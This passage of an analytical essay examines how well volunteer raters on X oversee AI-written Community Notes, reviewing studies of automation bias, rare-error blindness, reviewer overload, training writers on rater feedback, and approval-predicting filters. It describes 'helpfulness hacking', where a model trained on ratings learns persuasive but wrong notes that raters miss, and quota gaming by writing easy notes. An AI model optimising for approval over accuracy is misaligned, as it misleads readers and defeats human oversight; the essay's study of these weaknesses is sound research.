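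The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, did this with experts who verified the AI's scores. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they missed more than half of the errors. They caught large errors more often, flagging 55% of scores that were four points off and 29% of those two points off. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's were wrong.

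Other signs of habitual approval are easier to collect but weaker. Reviewers may spend less time on each draft, leave its sources unopened, or approve more as their workload grows. But an experienced reviewer may work quickly or already know the source, and approvals may rise because the drafts have improved. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that software reviewers approved more AI-written code over time and commented on it less, but nobody had measured whether the code got better, so improved code could also explain the change.

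X's public data include each rater's rating of a note and the tags they chose, but not how long they spent on it or whether they opened the links. Outsiders therefore cannot check two of the most useful signs that a rater checked the note.

### Deferring to the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested for it in a task close to note rating. Paid crowd workers judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences produced by Google's chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same sentences.

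The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Human checks are most useful in these cases.

For the next round, Jain and colleagues recruited workers from the same pool, including some who had taken part before, and split them into ten groups of about 72. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers in three of the groups on the 280 difficult sentences.

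| What the workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus written reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%, but Jain and colleagues report that the decline behind it is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Compared with workers who had no help, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out, which hid the over-reliance in the average, as the group's overall accuracy was not significantly different from the 67.3% of workers without help.

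Evidence without a conclusion was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Si and colleagues had already observed in 2023 that retrieved passages did not cause over-reliance the way AI explanations did. Jain and colleagues found that this also held for the sentences that were hardest for the AI.

A Community Note resembles the third row of the table more than the second, because it states a conclusion, explains it and links to evidence, all of which the rater sees at once. The comparison isn't exact, because raters on X judge the note itself rather than using it as advice about something else. They also see many notes on which a good AI writer would be confident, while this test used only difficult cases.

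Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached 80% accuracy. Among workers without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them when offered the bonus, so lack of effort explains only part of the problem.

Practice did not remove the problem either. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of workers from the same pool had risen to 82.7% on all the sentences. Seeing only the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now made them less accurate overall than they were without it.

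These results bear on a proposal by Li and colleagues to help raters audit notes with AI tools, for example by having one AI attack a note and another defend it. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version, in which workers saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This caused no over-reliance, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 64.9%, slightly lower than without AI help. Workers may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition. The model had no training in arguing both sides, so a better debate might help more.

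In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found over-reliance across a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Three raters formed a committee for each item, and their most common answer became the committee's answer. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason.

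On the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's help. Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong, so the committees with help corrected about 220 fewer of its errors. Accuracy on all items barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. With a different form of help from Google's Gemini, committees' accuracy on that model's errors fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though their overall accuracy rose.

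Showing raters alternatives did not prevent the problem. On one set of questions about deceptive models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they cannot simply have followed its ranking. The wrong answers may have been more convincing, or raters may have been prone to the same mistakes as the model.

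Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the fall. The size of the harm also varies between studies. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly and did not meaningfully change on the 76 it had answered wrongly.

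Expertise seems to give some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring sessions. Wrong suggestions led both groups to wrong decisions, but in most conditions the crowd workers followed them more often. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that showing people where to look is safer than telling them what to conclude.

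### Polish and weak sources

Reviewers may approve an explanation because it is well written. While testing CrowdNotes+, their system for writing and evaluating health notes with language models, Wu and colleagues concluded that raters on X "often reward stylistic fluency over factual rigor".

The researchers took health notes written by people, 634 that had reached Helpful status and 634 that raters had rejected. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each note's sources were relevant to the post, and then whether the note represented them accurately. Of the Helpful notes, 89% passed the relevance check and 75% passed both. Two human experts then reviewed the 89 Helpful notes that GPT-4.1 had judged to have relevant sources but to represent them inaccurately. They sorted the errors into claims that the source did not support, misreadings of the source, and overgeneralisations.

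This is good evidence that raters approve notes with weak sources, but it does not show that fluency is the reason, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how fluent the notes were. Raters may not have opened the links, or they may have already known that the note was right. For example, one post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note against it cited a page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines. A rater could know that the post was baseless and approve the note without reading the source.

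A note with a poor source can thus still be true. This may reconcile these results with those of Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They asked whether the notes were right, whereas GPT-4.1 checked notes against the sources they cited. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, and because the experts reviewed only notes it had faulted, they could not tell how often it passed a bad one.

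Raters do not seem to have approved notes blindly. In the same data, only 44% of the rejected notes passed both checks, compared with 75% of the Helpful notes. Wu and colleagues drew their sample from a larger set of 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful notes. If the same shares hold there, raters approved about 87% of the decided notes that passed and 64% of those that failed. Approval therefore falls when the sources are weak, but not by much. The gap could be wider in practice because these figures leave out Undecided notes, which may include many with weak sources.

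Researchers could isolate the effect of polish by writing a clumsy and a fluent version of the same wrong note and showing each to randomly chosen raters, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues did this. Whether polish sways raters will matter more as AI writers improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), an argument about AI-written research, points out that training on human feedback rewards output that appears correct to human judges. The remaining errors are therefore likely to be ones those judges miss. They may also look unlike human errors, so a reviewer who has learned to distrust sloppy spelling and angry language may not catch them.

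### Missing errors because they are rare

People who search for something rare tend to miss it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. It would make accurate AI writers harder to supervise, because a rater who has seen fifty accurate notes in a row may not expect the next one to be wrong.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells and told the students what it was. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

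Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images for prizes. One fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in feedback images, telling users after each one whether they had labelled it correctly. When a fifth of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Their expectations evidently depended on the feedback and not just on the images they had to label.

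The same method could work for notes. A platform could give volunteers practice notes with known mistakes and tell them afterwards which errors they missed. This would keep volunteers alert to errors and measure how many they catch. The practice notes would have to stay out of the real rating pool, and reviewing them would take some of the volunteers' time.

It is unclear how far the effect applies to Community Notes. Sorting cells depends on a quick visual impression, whereas a rater who doubts a note can open its source. It is also hard to know how rare wrong notes are. In the field test, about 4% of ratings of AI notes carried the tag for incorrect information. If about 4% of the notes were wrong, errors were rarer than cancerous cells in the students' hardest condition. But the 4% includes only errors that raters noticed or thought they noticed, and a strong prevalence effect would keep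 that number low by making raters miss more errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI output in high-stakes fields, argues that more accurate AI can take more effort to verify because the remaining errors are harder to find. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who showed that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as AI becomes more accurate, whereas volunteers on X are unpaid.

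Better drafts still reduce the number of missed errors, despite the prevalence effect. Suppose a filter cuts the number of wrong notes from 20 in every 100 to 10, and a reviewer's miss rate rises from 37% to 51%, roughly as in the two cell experiments. The number of wrong notes that get past the reviewer falls from about seven to five, a drop of only about a third even though the filter halved the errors.

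### Reviewers with too much to read

More drafts could also make reviewers less careful. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, a reviewer sees some sign of how risky each AI draft is and checks it only if the risk justifies the time. Each minute of checking delays every other task in the queue, so the longer the queue, the riskier a draft must seem before the reviewer checks it.

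For example, suppose a missed error counts as a loss of 10 units and the effort of checking a draft as a loss of one. A reviewer who always finds the error by checking should check every draft with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If congestion doubles the effort of checking, the cut-off rises to 20%, and drafts with a 15% risk go out unchecked. Skipping those drafts is a sensible response to a long queue rather than a sign of laziness. In the model, scrutiny can also fall just when AI drafts become more numerous and riskier.

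No published experiment appears to have tested this theory by varying how many notes Community Notes raters face or how tired they are. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, workers completed about 25 ratings an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In the last round, they completed about 13 an hour, and unaided workers were right 82.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the slower pace may have contributed. If so, rating more carefully could halve the number of notes the same volunteers can handle.

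The average volunteer on X does not seem overloaded. Raters gave about 5 million ratings a month in the R Street data, and about 605,000 people write or rate in a given month, which averages about eight ratings each. At the slower pace of 4.6 minutes per rating, that would take less than 40 minutes a month. But if the busiest 1% give 23.1% of all ratings, as *Two Fault Lines* found, they average about 190 each per month, which would take nearly 15 hours. These figures are rough and come from different periods, but they suggest that any rubber-stamping caused by workload would start among the most active raters, who also have the most influence on which notes get enough ratings.

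### Why volunteers may skip a note instead

Most of these experiments required people to give an answer, whereas volunteers on X can skip a note that looks like too much work.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* offers some evidence of when reviewers check notes and when they approve them by habit. The study covers 18 months of notes on about 2,250 posts about vaccines. Wack, Warren and Alam asked 382 survey participants how plausible the posts' claims were and how hard they would be to check. Notes on posts with harder-to-check claims received fewer ratings, mostly because they received fewer "helpful" ratings.

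That pattern is evidence against approval by habit. Raters can mark a note helpful in a moment without checking it. If they did so by habit, approvals should not have fallen on difficult posts, where skipping the check would save the most work. Instead, many raters seem to have left the decision to others. Wack and colleagues point out that this is easy to do, because the algorithm treats experienced raters as near-perfect substitutes for one another and no leaderboard rewards people who rate well. The data do not show whether raters who approved notes on difficult posts had checked them.

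Volunteers also reject AI notes fairly often, most commonly because they think the post did not need one. This shows that they are paying some attention, but they may not be checking facts, since a rater can see that a post is a joke and needs no note without opening any links. Raters who reject many notes as unnecessary could still be poor at catching wrong ones.

### When more raters do not help

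Several people have to approve a note on X, so their mistakes should partly cancel out. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, individual workers given search results and evidence were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences, while the majority vote was right on 84.5%.

A vote helps only if most voters are likely to be right. Suppose each rater independently has a chance p of spotting an error. The chance that at least two of three raters spot it is

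**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

This is larger than p when p is above one half and smaller when p is below it. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern. When one cell image in ten was cancerous, the average student missed just over half of the cancerous cells, and groups of seven missed more than individuals did.

The bridging algorithm is much stricter than a majority vote. In the simplified model used earlier to explain the floor of 10 ratings, a note with 10 raters needs all of them to approve it to reach Helpful status. With 20 raters, it can still qualify with one "not helpful" mark, and with 50, it can qualify with four. The table shows how likely a wrong note is to pass, assuming raters from both camps are equally likely to spot the error, everyone who spots it marks the note "not helpful", and everyone else approves it.

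| Chance that each rater spots the error | 10 raters | 20 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 74% | 90% |

In this model, more ratings help stop a wrong note only if more than about one rater in ten spots the error. If one in five spots it, the note will probably fail, and more ratings make this more certain. If only one in twenty does, approval is high enough for the note to pass, and more ratings raise its score, which was low only because few people had rated it.

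In the model, raters with the measured levels of automation bias would still stop nearly every wrong note. Roughly 45% of the answers from Jain and colleagues' workers were right even when they saw a wrong verdict with full reasoning, and the students caught almost half of the rare cancerous cells. Volunteers may do worse, because nobody pays them to check, and some who spot an error may scroll on without rating. But the bridging rule would fail only if about nine in ten of those who rate a note missed its error.

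However, averages obscure the dangerous cases, where raters are unlikely to notice the error. Many people will notice if a note misquotes a famous speech, but hardly anyone who hasn't read the paper will notice if it misstates what a medical trial measured. If the text is so fluent that raters from both camps miss the error, each new rater only repeats the mistake. About a quarter of the Helpful health notes in Wu and colleagues' results failed a check of their sources, which suggests that such notes exist.

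Human raters are still more useful for catching AI mistakes than a second AI would be. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (errors always occur together). Two AI models scored 0.60, while a model paired with people who had seen no AI answer scored 0.41. This supports X's rule that only people rate notes. But people's errors overlapped more with a model's after they had seen its answers, and raters on X always see the note.

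X could ask raters what they think of the post before showing them the note. Requiring people to make an initial decision before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance, according to research that Jain and colleagues cite. X could also ask a few raters on each note to open the source and say whether it supports the claim. If ten people each had a 5% chance of noticing an unsupported claim, there would be about a 60% chance that they all missed it, whereas one person who reliably read the source would catch it nearly every time.

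### Oversight in name only

Ben Green has argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse if people cannot do the job. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) quotes his warning that such policies may end up "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms". The paper gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its manual says the algorithm can make mistakes and encourages staff to override it where appropriate. If staff seldom recognise the mistakes, the instruction makes the tool look safer without making it more accurate.

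Green's argument depends on how well people catch errors, and the evidence on that is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a review of research from several disciplines, describes cases in which human operators did catch automated systems' mistakes. It also notes the irony that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform people, then rely on those same people to correct it.

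X is open to Green's criticism because it defends AI writing by saying that humans are still in charge. That claim is stronger for X than for COMPAS, because a draft stays hidden unless people approve it and anyone can recalculate the result from public ratings. But neither safeguard shows how many wrong notes the raters stop. If raters mostly judge a note's tone and whether the post needed one, they would be deciding what appears without having checked whether it is true.

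Experts could measure this by checking the accuracy of a random sample of AI notes with at least 10 ratings, then comparing how often accurate and wrong notes were displayed. Wrong notes are probably a small minority, so the sample would have to be large. If 10% of notes were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would include about 100 wrong ones, enough to tell whether raters let 5% or 20% of them be displayed.

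## Using raters' feedback to train and filter AI writers

A rating on X helps decide the status of one note. Developers can then reuse it to train models that write notes or predict which drafts the volunteer raters will like. The raters do no extra work, and if the predictions are good, they see fewer weak drafts.

### Rewarding a writer for agreement

Li and colleagues call their version of this idea reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. In RLCF, the reward is a prediction of the helpfulness score that a draft would get from X's raters.

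A developer first trains a separate reward model on past ratings. Given a post, a draft and a type of rater, this model predicts how that type of rater would rate the draft. The developer runs the predictions for many types of rater through the bridging algorithm, which returns an expected helpfulness score. The developer then trains the AI writer to produce more drafts with high expected scores.

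The bridging step matters because the simulated raters, like real ones, may come mostly from one camp. Suppose eight in ten belong to camp A in the earlier two-camp model and, for simplicity, leave out the penalties.

| Draft | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | Average approval | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 100% | 60% | 92% | 0.30 |
| Even-handed | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.40 |

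The slanted draft has the higher average approval, but RLCF would reward the even-handed one, which just reaches the threshold for display. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on a small group's choices between pairs of answers, without requiring approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

Li and colleagues suggest extra rewards for notes that try a new style, framing or line of research, to keep an AI writer trained on this score from settling on bland wording. They also suggest letting raters explain their marks in their own words, which would give the model more to learn from but take volunteers longer than choosing a tag. They propose RLCF but report no experiment with it.

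### A simulated jury

Some of the same researchers had already built a reward model of this kind. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used it to choose among finished drafts rather than to train a writer. A Supernote is an AI-written note that merges several Undecided notes on the same post.

For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidates from different combinations of the existing notes. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings then predicted how a random sample of real raters would mark each candidate. Its only information about each rater was their leniency and position on the viewpoint axis. The bridging method scored each candidate from these predictions, and the highest-scoring one became the Supernote if it also passed checks for neutral wording, opinion and working links.

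The network predicted individual ratings well on notes that were not in its training data, with an AUC of 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The simulated jury correctly identified the existing note with the highest real score for 76% of posts with two notes and 73% of posts with three, but only 49% of posts with more than three.

De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Without knowing which was which, participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up with 20 people, Supernotes beat randomly chosen candidate drafts 61.5% of the time. The jury therefore improved the choice of draft, but merging the notes probably accounted for much of the advantage over human notes.

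The choice of posts favoured the Supernotes, because De and colleagues included only posts where the jury had scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above the best existing note. When they calculated scores from the participants' actual ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, lower than the jury had predicted, and the existing notes averaged 0.24.

One possible reason is that each note had only about five ratings, and having so few ratings pulls a note's score towards zero. Another is that choosing the draft with the highest predicted score out of 100 tends to select one that the model overrates. The jury's predicted scores were off by 0.09 on average. If 100 drafts all deserved a score of 0.25 and their predictions had independent errors of that size, the highest prediction would be about 0.53. The real effect is smaller because drafts on the same post are similar and share prediction errors.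 But RLCF would search through far more than 100 drafts and could find many that the reward model overrates.

Supernotes would save ratings only if they replaced the notes they merge, and they can't be created until people have written those notes. De and colleagues measured which notes participants preferred, not how many ratings the method saved. They also paid participants to rate every note they were shown, whereas volunteers on X can scroll past notes without rating them.

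### A language model as judge

*GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) uses Undecided notes to identify what readers still need to know. It first lists the gaps in a post and its notes, such as a claim without evidence or two notes that contradict each other. It then searches the web for information to fill those gaps and writes a new note. It does not train on ratings, and it can work without existing notes. On a test set of 488 posts about US politics, GitSearch produced notes for 99%, while a method that summarises Undecided notes could cover only 54%.

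Singh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the notes for helpfulness and compared 300 of its ratings with those of human evaluators. The Spearman correlation was 0.449, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Kendall's tau, a related measure, was 0.376, which means that, ignoring ties, the model and the people ranked about 69% of pairs of notes in the same order. A filter built on such a model would therefore often keep the worse of two drafts.

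The study's results depended on whether the AI judge or people evaluated the notes. On posts where both methods could write a note, the AI judge gave GitSearch an average of 3.22 out of 5 and the summaries 3.13, a difference that was not significant. The human evaluators preferred GitSearch to the summaries in 81% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues suggest that because the judge compared every draft with a human-written Helpful note, it scored good notes too low when they used different wording or sources. A filter trained on past Helpful notes could make the same mistake.

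The evaluators also preferred GitSearch to the human-written Helpful notes in 69% of comparisons, mainly because it gave more context. But there were only two evaluators, both with research experience, and each assessed different posts. Their preferences don't show whether opposing camps on X would agree. GitSearch also searched for evidence long after the human writers wrote their notes, when more information may have been online.

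The judge rated the helpfulness of GitSearch's drafts 3.22 on average with Undecided notes and 2.99 without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the notes improve the drafts, but the averages come from different sets of posts. Posts that had attracted notes may have been easier to correct, so the comparison is weak evidence that the notes helped.

### What X uses

The Community Writer drafts notes with two models. One is Grok 4.20, a general model that follows detailed written instructions. The other is CN Grok, which X trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. CN Grok needs shorter instructions, which include the sources that users most often suggested when requesting a note. Miller and colleagues don't describe the reward used in this training, so X may have used RLCF or a simpler method.

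Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects each model's best draft. A series of filters then removes drafts that seem likely to fail. One filter, the Helpfulness Rejector, is another version of Grok, trained to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status on a particular post. Unlike the jury in *Supernotes*, it can search the web and open links. X makes it stricter on posts where users have shown less demand for a note.

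The Recent Context Rejector compares a draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and the 100 latest that raters rejected or that the writer deleted after poor ratings. It is instructed to reject a draft only if it repeats a specific, identifiable pattern from the failed notes. In June 2026, the Community Writer gained about 125 Helpful notes a day from the four feeds, so its 100 latest Helpful notes covered less than a day. X can therefore catch a repeated mistake quickly, but the examples soon drop out of the comparison.

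The Screenshot Rejector checks evidence instead of predicting approval. For posts with images or video, it compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If the note claims a photograph is from another event, the source has to show the same photograph.

| Feed | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Share of those that got a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
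| Small | 6,938 | 1,969 (28.4%) | 10.5% |
| Large | 41,922 | 12,496 (29.8%) | 7.9% |
| XL | 69,857 | 14,124 (20.2%) | 9.6% |
| XXL | 76,787 | 8,981 (11.7%) | 10.5% |

The success rate in the XXL feed is as high as in the Small feed, although the XXL feed has far fewer promising posts. Stricter filtering and the earlier selection of posts are probably part of the reason, but Miller and colleagues do not measure how much each filter contributes. X let the writer submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok note on a random 10% of posts. Comparing those pairs could show whether training on community feedback produces notes that raters prefer, but Miller and colleagues do not report a comparison.

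### Collaborative Notes

On 5 February 2026, X launched Collaborative Notes, which use contributors' ratings and suggestions to improve a draft by Grok while people are still rating it. The system reviews the new input and decides whether a revised version is a meaningful improvement. At first, only top writers could start such a note. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Engadget that the feature allows "continuous learning from community feedback" and that X might extend the suggestions to notes from the API.

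A suggestion can give the writer much more information than a rating. Someone who points out that a statistic covers the wrong year identifies what to fix, while the tag "Incorrect information" shows only that something is wrong.

Revision also makes ratings harder to use. If six people rate a draft and its text then changes, counting their ratings would credit the new version with approval nobody gave it, but discarding them would waste the raters' work.

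There is little evidence on how well the feature works, apart from the low median of five raters per note. Miller and colleagues exclude collaborative notes from their results because one post can have several. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share of published notes that AI and people wrote together, which doesn't measure whether the suggestions improved them. A better test would be to show the first and final versions of each note to different, randomly chosen raters.

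Social Media Today expects community suggestions to make AI notes more accurate but worries about using Grok because it has given false information about the Holocaust and a terrorist attack in France. Raters can reject a bad collaborative note but cannot make the system accept a correction.

### Drafts that raters never see

If a filter passes a bad draft, raters can reject it, and X can use the rejection to improve the filter. But raters don't see the good drafts that a filter withholds, so X gets no ratings that would reveal those mistakes.

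In June, the Community Writer drafted but did not submit notes for about 158,000 posts in the four feeds. Most of these drafts may well have deserved to be held back. But if just one in 50 would have reached Helpful status, X lost about 3,200 displayed notes, almost as many as the 3,500 the writer gained from those feeds.

Other writers' notes provide a partial check on withheld drafts. If a human note on the same post reaches Helpful status, X learns that the post deserved a note, but not whether the withheld draft was good. If nobody else writes a note on the post, X doesn't learn whether it deserved one either.

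X could estimate the loss by submitting a random 1% of the withheld drafts, or about 1,600 in four weeks. AI notes in the R Street data averaged 55 ratings each, so this would take about 87,000 ratings, less than 2% of a month's supply. If 2% of the sample reached Helpful status, the rate for all withheld drafts would probably be between 1.4% and 2.8%. X would need to exclude these notes from the writer's hit rate, or the writer would lose quota for taking part.

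Deleting notes early can make the problem worse, because a note that the Community Writer withdraws after three or four ratings becomes one of the 100 bad examples in the Recent Context Rejector. A few unusual raters could therefore block similar drafts that nobody has rated.

### Approval without accuracy

Training on ratings teaches a model to write what raters approve, including the errors they miss. In the CrowdNotes+ study, a quarter of the Helpful health notes failed a check of their sources. A model trained on notes like these would learn that notes with weak sources can still be approved. Li and colleagues call writing that earns high scores without being accurate "helpfulness hacking". *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a first-hand account of building an AI writer for election claims, reports that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may not get published.

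A filter that predicts rater approval can increase the share of published notes that are wrong. Suppose AI writers produce 800 accurate drafts, 100 clumsy wrong ones that raters always reject, and 100 persuasive wrong ones that raters approve as often as accurate ones. Without a filter, one in nine published notes is wrong. If a filter removes all the clumsy drafts and half of each other group, that share stays the same and raters save time. If it removes all the clumsy drafts but passes 80% of the persuasive wrong ones and only 50% of the accurate ones, the share rises to one in six. The filter would still seem to have improved the drafts, because the share of wrong drafts reaching raters falls from one in five to one in six.

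Using raters' feedback to train and filter AI writers is most dangerous if wrong notes can look more helpful than accurate ones. Using Grok both to write notes and to predict approval may add to the danger, because the filter may miss the same errors the writer makes. Checks that compare a note with its source are safer, but the Screenshot Rejector makes this comparison only for posts with images or video.

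### Subjects where raters seldom agree

Columbia Journalism Review points out that notes on divisive subjects often don't appear. Like the Notable Post Model, a filter trained on the results can learn to avoid these subjects, even if the notes were accurate.

A filter with a fixed cut-off can block every note on a topic where few notes succeed. Suppose it requires an 8% chance of reaching Helpful status and predicts 6% for every note on a political dispute. Without the filter, 60 of 1,000 such notes would be displayed, but with it none would. In practice, predictions differ between notes, so the strongest political drafts could still pass. X also relaxes the Helpfulness Rejector where users show more demand, which may let through more notes on disputed posts that many people ask about.

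X failed to flag 93.1% of the false midterm claims that the watchdog NewsGuard identified, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 of the posts had a note. Filters may have contributed, but so may disagreement among raters or a lack of proposed notes. Miller and colleagues give a topic breakdown for displayed notes but not for withheld drafts, so the effect of the filters remains unknown.

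Human writers can cover some of what the filters exclude. In June, 41% of posts with a Helpful note had no Helpful note written by an AI. Miller and colleagues report that human notes often do well on subjects that change quickly or require nuance. This works only if people keep writing notes, and their notes still need agreement from raters with different viewpoints.

### Other ways to stretch each rating

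Several other methods would save raters' time by giving software part of the work that people do now.

| Method | Evidence so far | What software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing approved notes on matching posts | Li and colleagues propose it but report no test | Whether a note fits another post |
| Grouping near-identical drafts | X applies a similar filter to its own revised notes | Which version raters see |
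| Sending raters to writers with good records | X does this in notifications; Miller and colleagues do not measure its effect | Which notes get attention first |
| AI critiques for raters | A simple version did not improve accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiment | Which objections raters consider |

Reusing notes could save the most ratings when a false claim spreads in many copies. If 50 posts repeat a claim, separate notes need about 500 ratings to reach the minimum of 10 each. X could instead get 10 ratings for one note and, for each of the other 49 posts, ask three people to confirm that the note fits, for a total of 157 responses.

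However, one of those copies might be a joke, or might quote the claim to criticise it. The AI writer in the field test sometimes misjudged such posts, and matching would leave that judgement to software. An error in the original note would also appear on all 50 posts. Li and colleagues suggest letting users vote against a match separately from the note, which would let people make some of these judgements.

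Grouping similar drafts and showing raters only one from each group could save many ratings, since raters in the field test usually gave the same mark to an AI note and a human note on the same post. But similarly worded drafts can differ in an important detail, such as a date that is wrong in one of them. If software shows raters only that draft, they may reject a correction that would have succeeded with the right date.

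X already limits repeat notes from its own AI writer. In June, the Community Writer redrafted notes for about 36,000 posts where its first note had not reached Helpful status. It submitted a revised note on only 1,363 of them, and 78 of those posts got a Helpful note. The filters kept most of the redrafts from reaching raters, though nobody knows how many of the withheld ones would have succeeded.

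When raters are sent first to notes by writers with good records, people still judge each note, but the priority affects which notes get enough ratings for a verdict. A top writer on X needs a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least 10 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones. The extra ratings from priority can help these writers keep their status while a newcomer's equally good note remains Undecided. X could measure this effect by sending some notifications for randomly chosen notes and comparing how many reach Helpful status.

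AI critiques also leave the verdict to the rater. Li and colleagues propose a debate between two models, which could save time if the critique points to the exact passage that contradicts the note. But a rater who reads only the arguments is judging which AI sounds more convincing, and if both models miss an error, the rater may never open the source that would reveal it.

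## Reports from bot operators and other overloaded reviewers

People who run small AI writers have to decide how much to check before a note reaches raters. A few have published accounts of how they decide, and so have people who review AI-written work elsewhere. These accounts are good evidence of how a rule or workload changes what someone does, but not of how common the change is, because people who feel overwhelmed have more reason to write about it than people who are coping.

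### An election bot that took up health

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several election cycles, described in October 2026 how she built an AI writer that produces notes on claims about US elections. Several language models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta still approves each note before the bot submits it, so a person has already reviewed it by the time volunteers on X judge it.

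One of the bot's notes answered a false claim that James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, had been in a mental institution. The claim went viral, and Elon Musk boosted it. Writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts that repeated it. The bot's note received five ratings, half the usual minimum for Helpful status. When DiResta checked the other notes, only about 2% had reached that status.

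A hundred notes need at least 1,000 ratings to get 10 each, all to correct one rumour. More drafts didn't help here. But the bot's note might have failed even with enough ratings, because raters often split along party lines on such claims. DiResta reports that the notes on the Los Angeles mayoral race did not fail for lack of ratings.

Subjects like these are bad for a writer's quota, so DiResta's bot began to write about health as well in order to submit more notes. Its notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, were popular and reached Helpful status, but raters reacted very badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer. Even within health, a writer can earn a larger quota more easily by avoiding the claims that do the most damage.

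A bot can also write easy notes to raise its quota for difficult ones. Suppose its election notes have a hit rate of 2% and its easy health notes 12%. If it writes only about elections, X's formula allows six notes a day. If half its notes are about health, its overall hit rate is 7% and it can submit 29 a day, about 14 of them on elections. This more than doubles its election coverage, but raters have 29 notes a day to rate instead of six, and half of them exist mainly to raise the quota.

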